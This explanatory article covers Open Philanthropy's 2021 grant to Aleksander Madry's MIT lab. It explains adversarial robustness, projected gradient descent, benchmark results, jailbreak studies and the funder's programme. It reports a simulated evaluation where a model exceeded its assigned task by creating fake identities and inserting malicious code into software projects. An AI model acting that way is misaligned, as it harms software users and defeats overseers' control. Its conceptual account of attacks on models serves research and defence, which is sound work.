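# Open Philanthropy's grant to MIT for Aleksander Madry's research on adversarial robustness

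## The grant and the research it names

In 2021 the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy recommended a three-year grant of $1,430,000 for Professor Aleksander Madry's research on adversarial robustness at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep behaving correctly on inputs chosen to make it fail. Open Philanthropy placed the grant in its focus area of potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence and described the research "as a means to improve AI safety". Catherine Olsson and Daniel Dewey were the grant investigators, the staff members who examine a proposed grant and argue for it internally.

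According to the charity evaluator GiveWell (2017), Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

That history explains why Open Philanthropy "recommended" the grant rather than making it. For most of its existence, Open Philanthropy advised one main donor on where to give. Good Ventures lists the MIT grant on its site, in almost the same words, as an Open Philanthropy recommendation. Open Philanthropy's staff probably chose the grant and Good Ventures paid for it, though neither organisation says this explicitly about this grant.

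### What the grant page contains

Open Philanthropy's page on the grant gives the amount, term, recipient, subject and focus area in two sentences. According to a note on the page, the grant investigators reviewed the text but did not write it, and MIT staff also reviewed it before publication. The phrase about AI safety may therefore not be how Olsson or Dewey would have put the case.

The page has no research plan, budget, milestones, forecasts or reservations. The review procedure doesn't explain their absence, because Open Philanthropy published its main reasons for a $100,000 gift to Stanford for machine learning security research under the same arrangement, with Dewey as investigator and the university's staff as reviewers. The first reason listed was its high opinion of the PhD student involved. Open Philanthropy published no such list for the MIT grant, which was fourteen times as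 large.

The month of the award is a little uncertain. A third-party database of grants dates it to February 2021, while Open Philanthropy's newsletter of 15 July (2021) lists it among grants announced in April, May and June. The two dates are compatible, because Open Philanthropy did not always announce grants at once. For example, the same newsletter includes a grant for the biosecurity researcher Kevin Esvelt, which Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology Media Lab — Kevin Esvelt's Research (2021)* dates to March.

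Open Philanthropy's list of grants to MIT has seven entries, only one of which is for adversarial robustness. Four others support Neil Thompson's research on the trends and impacts of AI and computing, and their much larger total is easy to credit to Madry by mistake. Thompson's grants were $550,688 in 2020, $13,277,348 in 2022, $2,911,324 in 2023 and $3,600,000 in 2025, about $20.3 million in all. His projects are economic and empirical. According to the grants database Longterm Wiki, the first grant covered the effect of better algorithms on economic growth, the computing power that machine learning methods use, and the cost of deep learning projects. The remaining two entries are for pneumonia diagnostics at MIT's Koch Institute and course development by the journalist Michael Specter. The list is not a full account of the funder's grants to the university. It omits Esvelt's grant, for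 example, because the funder files the MIT Media Lab as a separate organisation.

### What adversarial robustness means

Open Philanthropy defines adversarial examples, on the page of a later grant in the same field, as "inputs optimized to cause machine learning models to make mistakes". In the standard case, an attacker changes a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a model that classified the original correctly misclassifies the altered version.

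The MIT grant page cites no papers, but the best guide to what adversarial robustness meant in Madry's lab is a paper from four years before the grant, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). In it, Mądry (the paper uses the Polish spelling), Makelov and colleagues wanted to replace a series of defences against particular attacks with one general goal. They argued that in earlier work nobody could be certain an attack had found the worst possible input, or that a defence ruled out any well-defined class of attacks. The paper acknowledges support from the US National Science Foundation, Google and the Sloan Foundation.

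So they began by fixing what the attacker may do. Researchers now usually call this the threat model: a statement of what an attacker may change and by how much. In the 2017 paper the attacker may change every pixel of an image, each by at most a small amount ε. Mathematicians call the set of images within that limit an ℓ∞ ball around the original. The goal of training is then

```
minimise over θ:   E_(x,y)~D [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]
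```

where the symbols have these meanings:

- θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- x is an input, such as an image, and y is its correct label. D is the distribution from which such pairs come, and E is the average over it.
- δ is the change the attacker makes, and S is the set of changes the threat model allows.
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.

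Ordinary training minimises the average of L(θ, x, y), the loss on unaltered inputs. This formula adds the "max" inside the brackets, which combines attack and defence in one problem. The attacker solves the inner maximisation by picking, for each input, the allowed change that raises the loss most. The defender solves the outer minimisation by picking parameters that keep the average of those worst losses low. If the worst loss on an input is small enough, no allowed attack on that input can succeed.

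### Projected gradient descent

The inner problem is hard for a neural network, because the loss has many separate peaks within the allowed region and no formula locates the highest. Mądry and colleagues attacked it with projected gradient descent, or PGD, a standard method of constrained optimisation. (Here it climbs the loss; the "descent" is on the loss with its sign reversed.) It runs as follows:

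1. Start from a random point within the allowed distance ε of the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each pixel whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. If any pixel has now moved more than ε from its original value, pull it back to the limit. This is the projection.
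5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, and perhaps begin again from another random point.

Suppose a linear classifier takes three numbers, multiplies them by the weights 2, −1 and 0.5, adds the results, and outputs "cat" if the total is positive. The input (0.6, 0.6, 0.4) is a cat, and the classifier labels it correctly because its score is 1.2 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. An attacker can change each number by at most ε = 0.25, in steps of α = 0.1, starting for simplicity from the input itself. To lower the score, the attacker must reduce the first and third numbers, whose weights are positive, and raise the second, whose weight is negative. The last column gives the usual logistic loss, ln(1 + e^−score).

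| Step | Input | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.60, 0.40) | 0.80 | 0.371 |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.70, 0.30) | 0.45 | 0.493 |
| 2 | (0.40, 0.80, 0.20) | 0.10 | 0.644 |
| 3 | (0.35, 0.85, 0.15) | −0.075 | 0.731 |

The third step would have gone to (0.3, 0.9, 0.1), but each number would then be 0.3 from its starting value, so the projection pulls it back to the limit of 0.25. The score is now negative, the classifier gives the wrong answer, and further steps change nothing.

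A linear classifier doesn't need these repeated steps. Its gradient points the same way everywhere, so the worst score is the original score minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or 0.8 − 0.25 × 3.5 = −0.075. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), reaches it in one step of size ε. In a deep network the gradient changes direction as the input moves, so several small steps find worse inputs than one large one. The formula also suggests that images are so vulnerable because even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and tiny changes to all of them add up in the score.

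Adversarial training defends against such attacks by training a model on the worst inputs an attack can find. In the toy case, the trainer would compute the loss at (0.35, 0.85, 0.15) and adjust the weights to reduce it there. Weights of 2, 0 and 0 would do better on this input. The clean score rises to 1.2 and the attacker can take away at most 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which leaves 0.7, so the model still classifies the image as a cat. For a real network, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on each batch of training images and then took an ordinary training step on the altered versions. By Danskin's theorem, this reduces the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. They acknowledged that neither condition holds exactly for their networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in their experiments.

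The guarantee concerns the true maximum of the loss, but PGD finds only a local one. Mądry and colleagues found evidence that this might be good enough by restarting the attack 100,000 times from random points around individual images. The local maxima it reached were far apart, but their loss values were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies on gradients alone. They did not rule out isolated higher maxima, so the conjecture was well supported but not proven.

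The same experiments showed that training against the one-step FGSM attack at large ε protected the network only against that attack and left it vulnerable to PGD. They also showed that robustness required larger networks. When trained against PGD, small networks predicted the same class for every image, although they could learn to classify unaltered images.

### The 2017 results and the benchmark since

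Mądry and colleagues tested the method on two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes). On MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, they allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3. This is a large change, since a limit just above 0.5 would let an attacker turn every image uniformly grey. On CIFAR-10 they allowed changes of up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table shows the share of test images that the adversarially trained networks classified correctly.

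| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One-step attack (FGSM) | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Strongest PGD attack on the network itself | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Strongest attack built on a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

With ordinary training, the same MNIST network scored 99.2% on clean digits and 6.4% under the one-step attack, so adversarial training was a large success on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory". Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on clean images, which was 95.2% for their wide CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training. Even so, they wrote that "secure neural networks are within reach".

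Researchers still measure progress on CIFAR-10 with the same limit of 8 out of 255. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) treats the public leaderboard RobustBench as the reference benchmark, with a set of attacks called AutoAttack as its standard tool. The model ranked first on RobustBench classifies 93.68% of clean images and 73.71% of attacked ones correctly. Its developers trained it in 2024, using 300 million additional synthetic images. The best accuracy on attacked images has thus risen from 45.8% to 73.71%, against a tougher set of attacks than the 2017 paper used. This is real progress on a task that ordinary image classifiers had nearly solved by 2019, but changes that are supposed to be negligible still lower the top-ranked model's accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

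RobustBench ranks MeanSparse, a 2024 model, second because another attack lowered its score to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names it the most robust model based on its score of 75.28% under AutoAttack. Researchers still have to worry that an attack may not have found the worst input. For example, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) describes a new kind of classifying layer whose abrupt internal switches make standard gradient attacks ineffective, so Wang had to devise a separate attack to test it fairly.

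Robust models also still classify ordinary images less accurately. Bunzel compared the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard with conventionally trained ones and found that they trail the best conventional model by an average of 12 percentage points on clean images. The gap is 7.6 points against conventional models of the same or similar architecture, close to the 7.9 points between the two figures for the 2017 network. The ten most robust models trail the best conventional model by only 5.9 points. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, attackers may make changes only half as large, yet the average robust model still classifies only 46.7% of attacked images correctly.

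The CIFAR-10 score may not go much higher, and the threat model itself may be part of the reason. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the paper behind the top-ranked model, projects that performance will level off below 100% regardless of how much data and computing power are used. People shown the attacked images that the model had misclassified also got many of them wrong. Limiting how much each pixel may change is mathematically convenient, but it evidently allows some images that no longer match their labels, and no model should be expected to recover the original labels from those.

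## Why robustness research might make advanced AI safer

Open Philanthropy must have expected more from Madry's research than a better score on CIFAR-10, which would not by itself reduce the risks from advanced AI. It did not explain on the MIT grant page how the research might reduce those risks, but it gave fuller reasons when it funded similar work.

### Open Philanthropy's reasons for similar work

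The closest case is the $100,000 gift to Stanford for Professor Dan Boneh and his PhD student Florian Tramèr. Open Philanthropy wrote that machine learning security "probes worst-case performance of learned models". It considered this a promising way to ensure that models are "doing the right thing" in a way that generalises, and expected excellent work in the area to be very important for AI safety. It also thought more money for such areas would move the field in a good direction, and called the gift "a small nudge".

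Open Philanthropy made a much smaller payment for a similar reason. It reimbursed Daniel Kang, Jacob Steinhardt, Yi Sun and Alex Zhai $2,351 for technology costs while they studied robustness, especially to "unforeseen adversaries", because it believed the project would speed up progress in "adversarial, worst-case robustness".

Open Philanthropy gave its fullest reasoning in a list of research topics for applicants to its AI fellowship. Under "Reliability", it warned that a deployed system will probably receive inputs that differ from its training data, or that somebody has designed to manipulate it, and may perform arbitrarily badly on them. Such failures could do more harm as AI systems become more influential.

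Applying these reasons to the MIT grant is an inference. It seems a fairly safe one, because the subject is the same and Dewey investigated the Stanford gift, the $2,351 contract and the MIT grant. But he and Olsson may have had other reasons that Open Philanthropy never published. With that caveat, the argument for the grant probably went something like this:

1. Advanced AI systems must avoid rare but catastrophic failures, so their worst-case behaviour matters as well as their average performance.
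2. Small changes to images are a tractable instance of that problem.
3. Methods that work on images, or the researchers who develop them, will carry over to advanced systems.

Open Philanthropy almost stated the point about worst-case behaviour explicitly. The steps about images and carry-over are a reconstruction, but without them it is hard to see why a funder worried about advanced AI would pay for this research.

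### Rare failures

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) considers settings where a single mistake could be catastrophic. Developers might pay people to check tens of thousands of a model's outputs during training, but they could not afford to check hundreds of millions in use. If a model fails catastrophically once in a million outputs, a check of 50,000 random outputs has only about a 5% chance of catching a failure, yet the model would fail about 300 times in 300 million outputs. To find such failures before the model is in use, developers have to search for them deliberately, as adversarial attacks do.

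Nearly every model fails on some input, but that input may never come up if nobody is searching for it. The worst case may therefore be a poor guide to how a system will behave when only trusted people use it. It is a much better guide for a public chatbot, or for an AI agent that reads web pages and emails written by strangers, who may look for inputs that cause failures.

Rare failures also happen without an attacker. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) gave the example of a self-driving car that encounters a stop sign printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. They suggested that systems built to withstand adversaries might also handle such unusual events better. That is plausible, but they offered it as a research direction rather than a finding. The case for studying worst-case behaviour is therefore strongest where somebody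 has a motive to attack.

Developers could also leave the model as it is and add a filter to block dangerous outputs. The filter is usually a machine learning model too, so they would need it to be robust instead.

### What the image experiments revealed

The best evidence that adversarial examples are more than a quirk of image classifiers comes from Madry's own lab. This matters because studying a mere quirk would teach us little about other systems. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that ordinary training rewards a model only for accuracy, so the model uses any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns too faint for people to notice. An attacker can then change those faint patterns without visibly changing the image.

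They defined a feature as a function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the definitions are

```
useful feature:           E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ,  with ρ > 0
robustly useful feature:  E[ min_{δ ∈ S} y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ,  with γ > 0
```

where E is again an average and S the attacker's allowed changes. A useful feature agrees with the label on average, and a robustly useful one still does after the attacker has made the most damaging allowed change. Suppose y · f(x) averages 0.4 and the attacker can always lower it by 0.5. The average becomes −0.1, so the feature now points towards the wrong class. It was useful but not robust.

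Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by building new training sets from CIFAR-10. To make a "robust" dataset, they tried to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network uses:

1. Pass a training image through the adversarially trained network and record the values in its second-to-last layer.
2. Take another training image at random, so that its content has no connection with the first image's label.
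3. Adjust the second image by gradient descent until it produces nearly the same values in that layer as the first.
4. Give the adjusted image the first image's label.

They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinarily trained network at step 1. The attacker's limit here is on the square root of the summed squared pixel changes (the ℓ2 norm), so the scores are not comparable with those for the 2017 networks.

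| Training | Unaltered images | Attack limit 0.25 | Attack limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on the robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on the control dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing the data alone raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.49% to 48.20%, without adversarial training of the new network. Adversarial training achieved much higher accuracy, but this result shows that much of the vulnerability comes from the data.

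In a second experiment, the researchers chose a different class as a target for each image, made a small adversarial change so that an ordinary network assigned the image to that class, and relabelled the image to match. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled. Yet when the targets were random, a new network trained only on these images correctly classified 63.3% of the normal, correctly labelled test images, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

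The researchers also chose the targets by a fixed rule, labeling every dog "frog", for example. Everything a person could see in the training images now consistently indicated the wrong answer, but the new network still scored 43.7% on the normal test. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the scores were 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with the fixed rule.

The small adversarial changes must therefore have carried real information about the classes. When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make the changes instead, the scores on CIFAR-10 fell to 25.2% and 5.8%. They did not claim to have found the only cause of adversarial examples, and they cited a construction by Preetum Nakkiran in which the changes carry no such information. They also acknowledged that the visible content may have helped slightly in the random-target case, but that can't explain the 43.7%,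 because under the fixed rule relying on the visible content would have led to wrong answers.

This makes image classifiers a good small example of a larger problem. A model can score 95% on a standard test while relying on patterns that people cannot see and would not have chosen, and the score won't reveal this. If Olsson and Dewey cared about models "doing the right thing" for reasons that generalise, image classifiers let researchers measure whether models did so. The result also suggests that higher accuracy won't remove the problem, since ordinary training doesn't penalise a model for relying on a useful but fragile feature.

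But the same paper implies that success on images would be limited evidence, because what counts as robust depends on which changes people decide should not matter. In a simplified mathematical case with two overlapping classes, Ilyas and colleagues showed that training against an ℓ2 attacker brings the classifier's measure of distance closer to the ℓ2 norm. In effect, the trainer has specified that small changes by this measure are unimportant. A model would still have to learn some other way which differences matter in a legal contract or a request for medical advice.

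### Realistic attackers

Real attackers seldom have to keep their changes small. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that malware doesn't need to resemble any particular harmless program, as long as it gets past the detector. Someone evading a copyright filter can rotate an image or distort it in some new way. Hendrycks and colleagues urged researchers to study attacks that people can see and attacks that defenders don't know about in advance.

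The reply is that the restriction makes failures easy to recognise. If a change is too small to alter the right answer, any other answer from the model is a mistake, so no person has to judge each case. This is only mostly true at the usual limit for CIFAR-10, as the human tests on misclassified images showed. Hendrycks and colleagues accepted that simplified problems help drive progress, but objected mainly to one of them getting too much attention.

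Open Philanthropy's staff very likely knew about this objection. The $2,351 contract was for work on unforeseen attacks, and Olsson had co-authored a 2018 paper, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. Ziegler and colleagues cite that paper for their decision not to limit the attacker's inputs.

It is unclear whether even the simplified problem is tractable. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences. Tramèr, who is also connected with the Stanford gift, led the work, and Madry was a co-author. They substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, even though nearly all the original developers had already tried attacks tailored to their own defence. Most of the defences did not increase robustness at all. The team needed only more careful use of known techniques, and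 concluded that this kind of testing cannot be automated.

Robustness is "tractable" in the sense that researchers can state the problem exactly and find out when they have failed, but the word was too optimistic in 2021 if it meant that a solution was near. The habit of attacking a defence with full knowledge of how it works may be more useful for safety than any of the defences themselves.

### Adversarial training on text

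The 2022 experiment by Ziegler and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tested fairly directly whether the method carries over. In its deliberately simple task, a language model received three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, which must not introduce any injury to a character. A second model, the classifier, scored each proposed sentence for injury and blocked those above a threshold. The researchers counted any injurious sentence that passed the classifier as a catastrophic failure.

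The team first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled examples from fan fiction. They then attacked it in three rounds and added the successful attacks to its training data:

- Contractors wrote 1,492 training examples by hand, trying to get injuries past the classifier.
- The language model GPT-3 paraphrased earlier examples, which produced 12,514 more.
- Contractors wrote another 4,904 with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements.

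Each time, the team removed the same number of ordinary examples, so any improvement came from the kind of data and not the amount. They also set the threshold so low that the classifier blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences. This hardly affected the stories, because the generator could try again.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a contractor to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
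| Time for a contractor to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injurious examples missed in ordinary test data | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the attackers' work without measurably harming ordinary performance. That is encouraging, especially since robustness reduced accuracy in the image results. But a contractor could still break the final classifier in under half an hour, so the method is far from ruling out catastrophic failure. The contractors' later examples also tended to be borderline, such as a story that only implied a past death, while the researchers found failures involving direct injury when they used the tool themselves. The doubling may therefore partly reflect the limits of these particular attackers.

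The ordinary test can't show whether the model became more reliable in normal use, because two misses before and two after are too few to detect even a large improvement. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged that random sampling is a very expensive way to measure failures this rare.

The general loop of finding the worst inputs and training on them carried over from images. People now did much of the inner maximisation in the min-max formula, because text has no obvious equivalent of ε and the team had no automatic way to judge whether a new sentence described an injury. The tool still used gradients, as the image work had, to pick out influential words.

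More recent work suggests that the techniques may carry over more than this. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) describes a detector for hostile instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. Its developers trained it on small changes to the numerical representation of a text, even though the changed numbers need not correspond to any real sentence. Madry's lab did something similar with pixels. On one of two benchmarks, the detector could reduce the share of successful attacks to below 10% with a small loss of usefulness. The developers concluded that the conventional toolkit for adversarial machine learning might apply to this problem, though one successful detector is limited evidence for that.

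Open Philanthropy seems to have had doubts about relying on adversarial training alone, since its 2025 call for proposals listed "alternatives to adversarial training" among its priorities.

### How well language-model defences hold up

Outside such experiments, the main practical test is the jailbreak, an input that gets a language model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported finding jailbreaks that worked across a range of harmful requests in every system it had tested. It also found improvement. For some kinds of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier.

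Results from 2026 are similarly uneven. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares how much an attacker must spend to jailbreak four leading models. The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were broken for less than $300 each, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the same tests. The difference between the companies is large, although the models that withstood the tests might still fail against attackers with more time or money.

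Progress can also reverse. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 5.76% for Opus 4.8 to 2.72% for Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% for Fable 5.1. Under attacks that adapted to the model's responses, much of Fable 5's advantage over Fable 5.1 came from declining to engage with more of the requests. Declining more requests provides a kind of safety, but it doesn't require a model to be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

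Some lessons from research on image models also hold for language models. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that in both fields, defences that look robust against a fixed set of attacks have repeatedly failed once attackers adapted. Other findings carry over less clearly. Mądry and colleagues found in 2017 that robustness required larger networks, but *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that size did not predict robustness among seven language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Those models came from five developers and differed in much besides size, so the result does not clearly contradict the earlier one. One defence in the same study cut successful attacks from 45% to 5% on one model but did not reduce them on another, so a method that works in one setting may not transfer to others.

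None of these tests isolates how much today's safeguards owe to research on images. It is easier to show that researchers moved from one area to the other. When discussing the failures of language-model defences, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* cites a 2025 paper by Maksym Andriushchenko, Francesco Croce and Nicolas Flammarion, who all helped create the image benchmark RobustBench. People who learned to break image defences went on to break language-model defences, which is the kind of result a funder hoping to "nudge" a field would want. This doesn't show whether they would have done so without philanthropic money.

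### Attacks and wrong goals

So far the failures have mostly involved someone trying to cause them. Much of the concern about advanced AI is instead about systems that work exactly as trained but pursue the wrong goal. Open Philanthropy's list for fellowship applicants put unusual and adversarial inputs under "Reliability" and badly specified goals under "Reward learning". Hendrycks and colleagues also treated robustness and alignment as separate problems. Adversarial robustness addresses failure under attack, and it could make a system with a bad goal harder to divert from that goal.

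A recent test shows how harm can arise without an attacker. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), UK AISI asked OpenAI's model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, in a fully simulated environment and with the filters that normally block such activity switched off. In 29.2% of the simulations, the model created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated software projects (Constantin, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026). The model may have pursued its assigned task too aggressively rather than acted on a settled bad goal. In either case, resistance to tampering would not have helped, because nobody had tampered with the input.

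Adversarial training, in the broad sense that Ziegler and colleagues used, might help. Developers could search for situations in which a model behaves like this and train it to behave differently. But the method depends on overseers being able to recognise a catastrophic action. Recognising an injury in a short story is easy, but recognising a catastrophic action could be very hard when a capable system conceals what it is doing.

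Robustness can directly affect the goals a system learns. Developers often train one network to score another's behaviour, as a stand-in for human judgement. Training then favours whatever outputs score highly, including those that score well only because the scoring network is wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues compared these errors to adversarial examples and argued that learned reward functions therefore need adversarial robustness. The training process can exploit the errors without any human attacker. Open Philanthropy similarly wrote that reliability failures could be especially harmful if they caused a system to learn its objective incorrectly. A robust scoring network would be harder to exploit, though developers would still have to choose the right thing to score.

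## The grant's place in Open Philanthropy's funding of academic research

The MIT grant was the largest of at least twelve that Open Philanthropy recommended in 2021 for university research on robustness. They look like parts of a single programme. Olsson investigated at least eight of them, some alone and others with Dewey or their colleague Nick Beckstead, and Open Philanthropy repeatedly described the grants "as a means to improve AI safety". This was standard wording, so it is little evidence of what Olsson and Dewey thought of Madry's work in particular.

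### The twelve grants of 2021

Nearly all the grants were for adversarial robustness alone. According to Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* (2021), Robin Jia's grant also covered "out-of-distribution generalization", a model's ability to cope with inputs unlike its training data.

| Researcher | University | Amount | Date | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
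| Aleksander Madry | MIT | $1,430,000 | 2021, probably February | Open Philanthropy |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | $730,000 | 2021 | Good Ventures |
| Wieland Brendel | Tübingen | $590,000 | 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Shibani Santurkar | Stanford | $330,792 | 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
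| Dawn Song | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | August 2021 | Good Ventures |
| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | $300,000 | 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | January 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Aditi Raghunathan | UC Berkeley | $87,829 | August 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
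| Total | | $5,374,413 | | |

Raghunathan, now a professor at Carnegie Mellon, was a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley at the time. The amount listed for her is the one Open Philanthropy gave after an update in July 2023. MIT's share of the total is 26.6%.

Nearly all the grants ran for three years, so Wagner, Song and Kolter each received about $110,000 a year, while Madry's lab received about $477,000. Open Philanthropy did not explain the difference. Olsson and Dewey may have thought more highly of Madry's lab, or the lab may have been larger and able to use more money.

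A later grant allows a rough estimate of how many students the MIT grant could have supported. In January 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended another $114,000 for Xie's lab, to cover salaries and other costs for two graduate students, according to Good Ventures' *University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research (2023)* (2023). If that grant covered one year, each student cost $57,000 a year, and at that rate MIT's $1.43 million would have supported about eight students for three years. The number would be lower if students cost more at MIT, or if Madry's lab spent part of the money on computing.

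Three of the other grantees had worked with Madry. Schmidt and Tsipras were his co-authors on the 2017 paper about adversarial training, and Santurkar and Tsipras on the 2019 paper about fragile features. Together, the four received $2,821,584, or 52.5% of the total. The programme was therefore less diversified than a list of eight universities suggests, and about half the money was at risk if the group's approach failed. This concentration isn't surprising in a small field where the group had written some of the best-known papers.

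Much of the money went to people near the start of their careers. Open Philanthropy described the grants to Schmidt, Brendel, Tsipras, Jia and Xie as support for early-career research. Together with Raghunathan's postdoctoral grant, they make up 43% of the total. Santurkar's grant probably belongs in this group too, since she received the same amount as Tsipras at the same university. Including it raises the share to 49%.

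That year Open Philanthropy recommended a larger grant than Madry's to another academic AI researcher, Percy Liang. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)* records $1,500,000 over three years for his research on AI safety and alignment, the problem of getting capable AI systems to do what their designers intend. Open Philanthropy said it hoped the grant would speed up progress on technical problems and "help to build a pipeline for younger researchers". It probably had similar hopes for the robustness grants, since many of them went to young researchers.

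### The early strategy

In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Open Philanthropy's leaders Berger and Oehlsen describe a strategy that fits these grants well. They recall that the field was very young when Open Philanthropy entered it in 2015, and that nobody knew which interventions would help. For example, it was unclear whether tighter regulation would reduce catastrophic risks or shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. Open Philanthropy therefore supported academic research, set up institutions to study policy, and tried to bring more people into the field.

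It also gave grantees "substantial flexibility" to pursue what they thought was promising. Many of them disagreed about what the risks were and how to reduce them, which Berger and Oehlsen considered a strength of the approach.

A three-year grant to a professor is a slow way to reduce a risk, so the strategy made much more sense if advanced AI was some way off than if it was only a few years away. In 2016 Open Philanthropy estimated at least a 10% chance that AI would transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution within 20 years. This was bold at the time, but it still left a good chance that a student who started a PhD in 2021 would finish it, and perhaps train students of their own, before the most dangerous systems arrived.

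Berger and Oehlsen were describing the whole AI programme, four years after the robustness grants, and they didn't discuss those grants individually. Still, a policy of giving grantees latitude would help explain why Open Philanthropy published no milestones for Madry's lab. It would also mean that Madry didn't have to share the funder's views about advanced AI.

A later grant to the University of Tübingen suggests that a professor could have considerable latitude in spending a grant. Open Philanthropy described $575,000 for Matthias Bethge as support for research on adversarial robustness. The university's own record, *General support for Professor Bethge's research in the field of Computational Neuroscience* (2023), lists the same money as general support for his research and lab. If both descriptions are accurate, adversarial robustness was Open Philanthropy's reason for giving and only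 loosely limited how the lab could spend the money. The MIT grant may have worked the same way, although MIT has published no comparable record of it.

Robustness was prominent in the AI programme at the time. *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* (Karnofsky, 2021) listed "a number of grants" for adversarial robustness among the highlights of 2020, along with continued support for two well-known research centres. However, the known award dates all fall in 2021, starting with Xie's in January, and the reason for the mismatch is unknown.

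The twelve robustness grants together came to less than 3% of the more than $200 million that Karnofsky expected Open Philanthropy to recommend across its main areas in 2021. He also wrote that Open Philanthropy had put its impact evaluation work on hold and did not expect significant progress on it that year. Grant investigators could still have followed Madry's work closely, but a separate team was unlikely to assess what the grants achieved.

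### Renewals and new grantees

Open Philanthropy renewed its support for at least two of the twelve researchers. Xie received the $114,000 for two students, and after moving to Carnegie Mellon, Raghunathan received $343,235 over three years. Open Philanthropy lists no second grant to MIT for Madry's research.

The lack of a renewal is weak evidence of how Open Philanthropy judged Madry's lab. Most of the original grants were not renewed, and the two that were had been the smallest. Open Philanthropy may have thought that a large, well-known lab could find money elsewhere, or Madry may not have asked for more.

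Good Ventures' *Arizona State University — Adversarial Robustness Research* (2022) also records a grant to a new grantee, Chaowei Xiao, who received $200,000 over three years in August 2022. When Xiao moved to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the remaining $180,707 was transferred there. Arizona State had therefore used less than 10% of the money by March 2024, more than halfway through the term. An academic grant's official term can be a poor guide to when the research happens, which matters when matching a lab's papers to a funder's dates.

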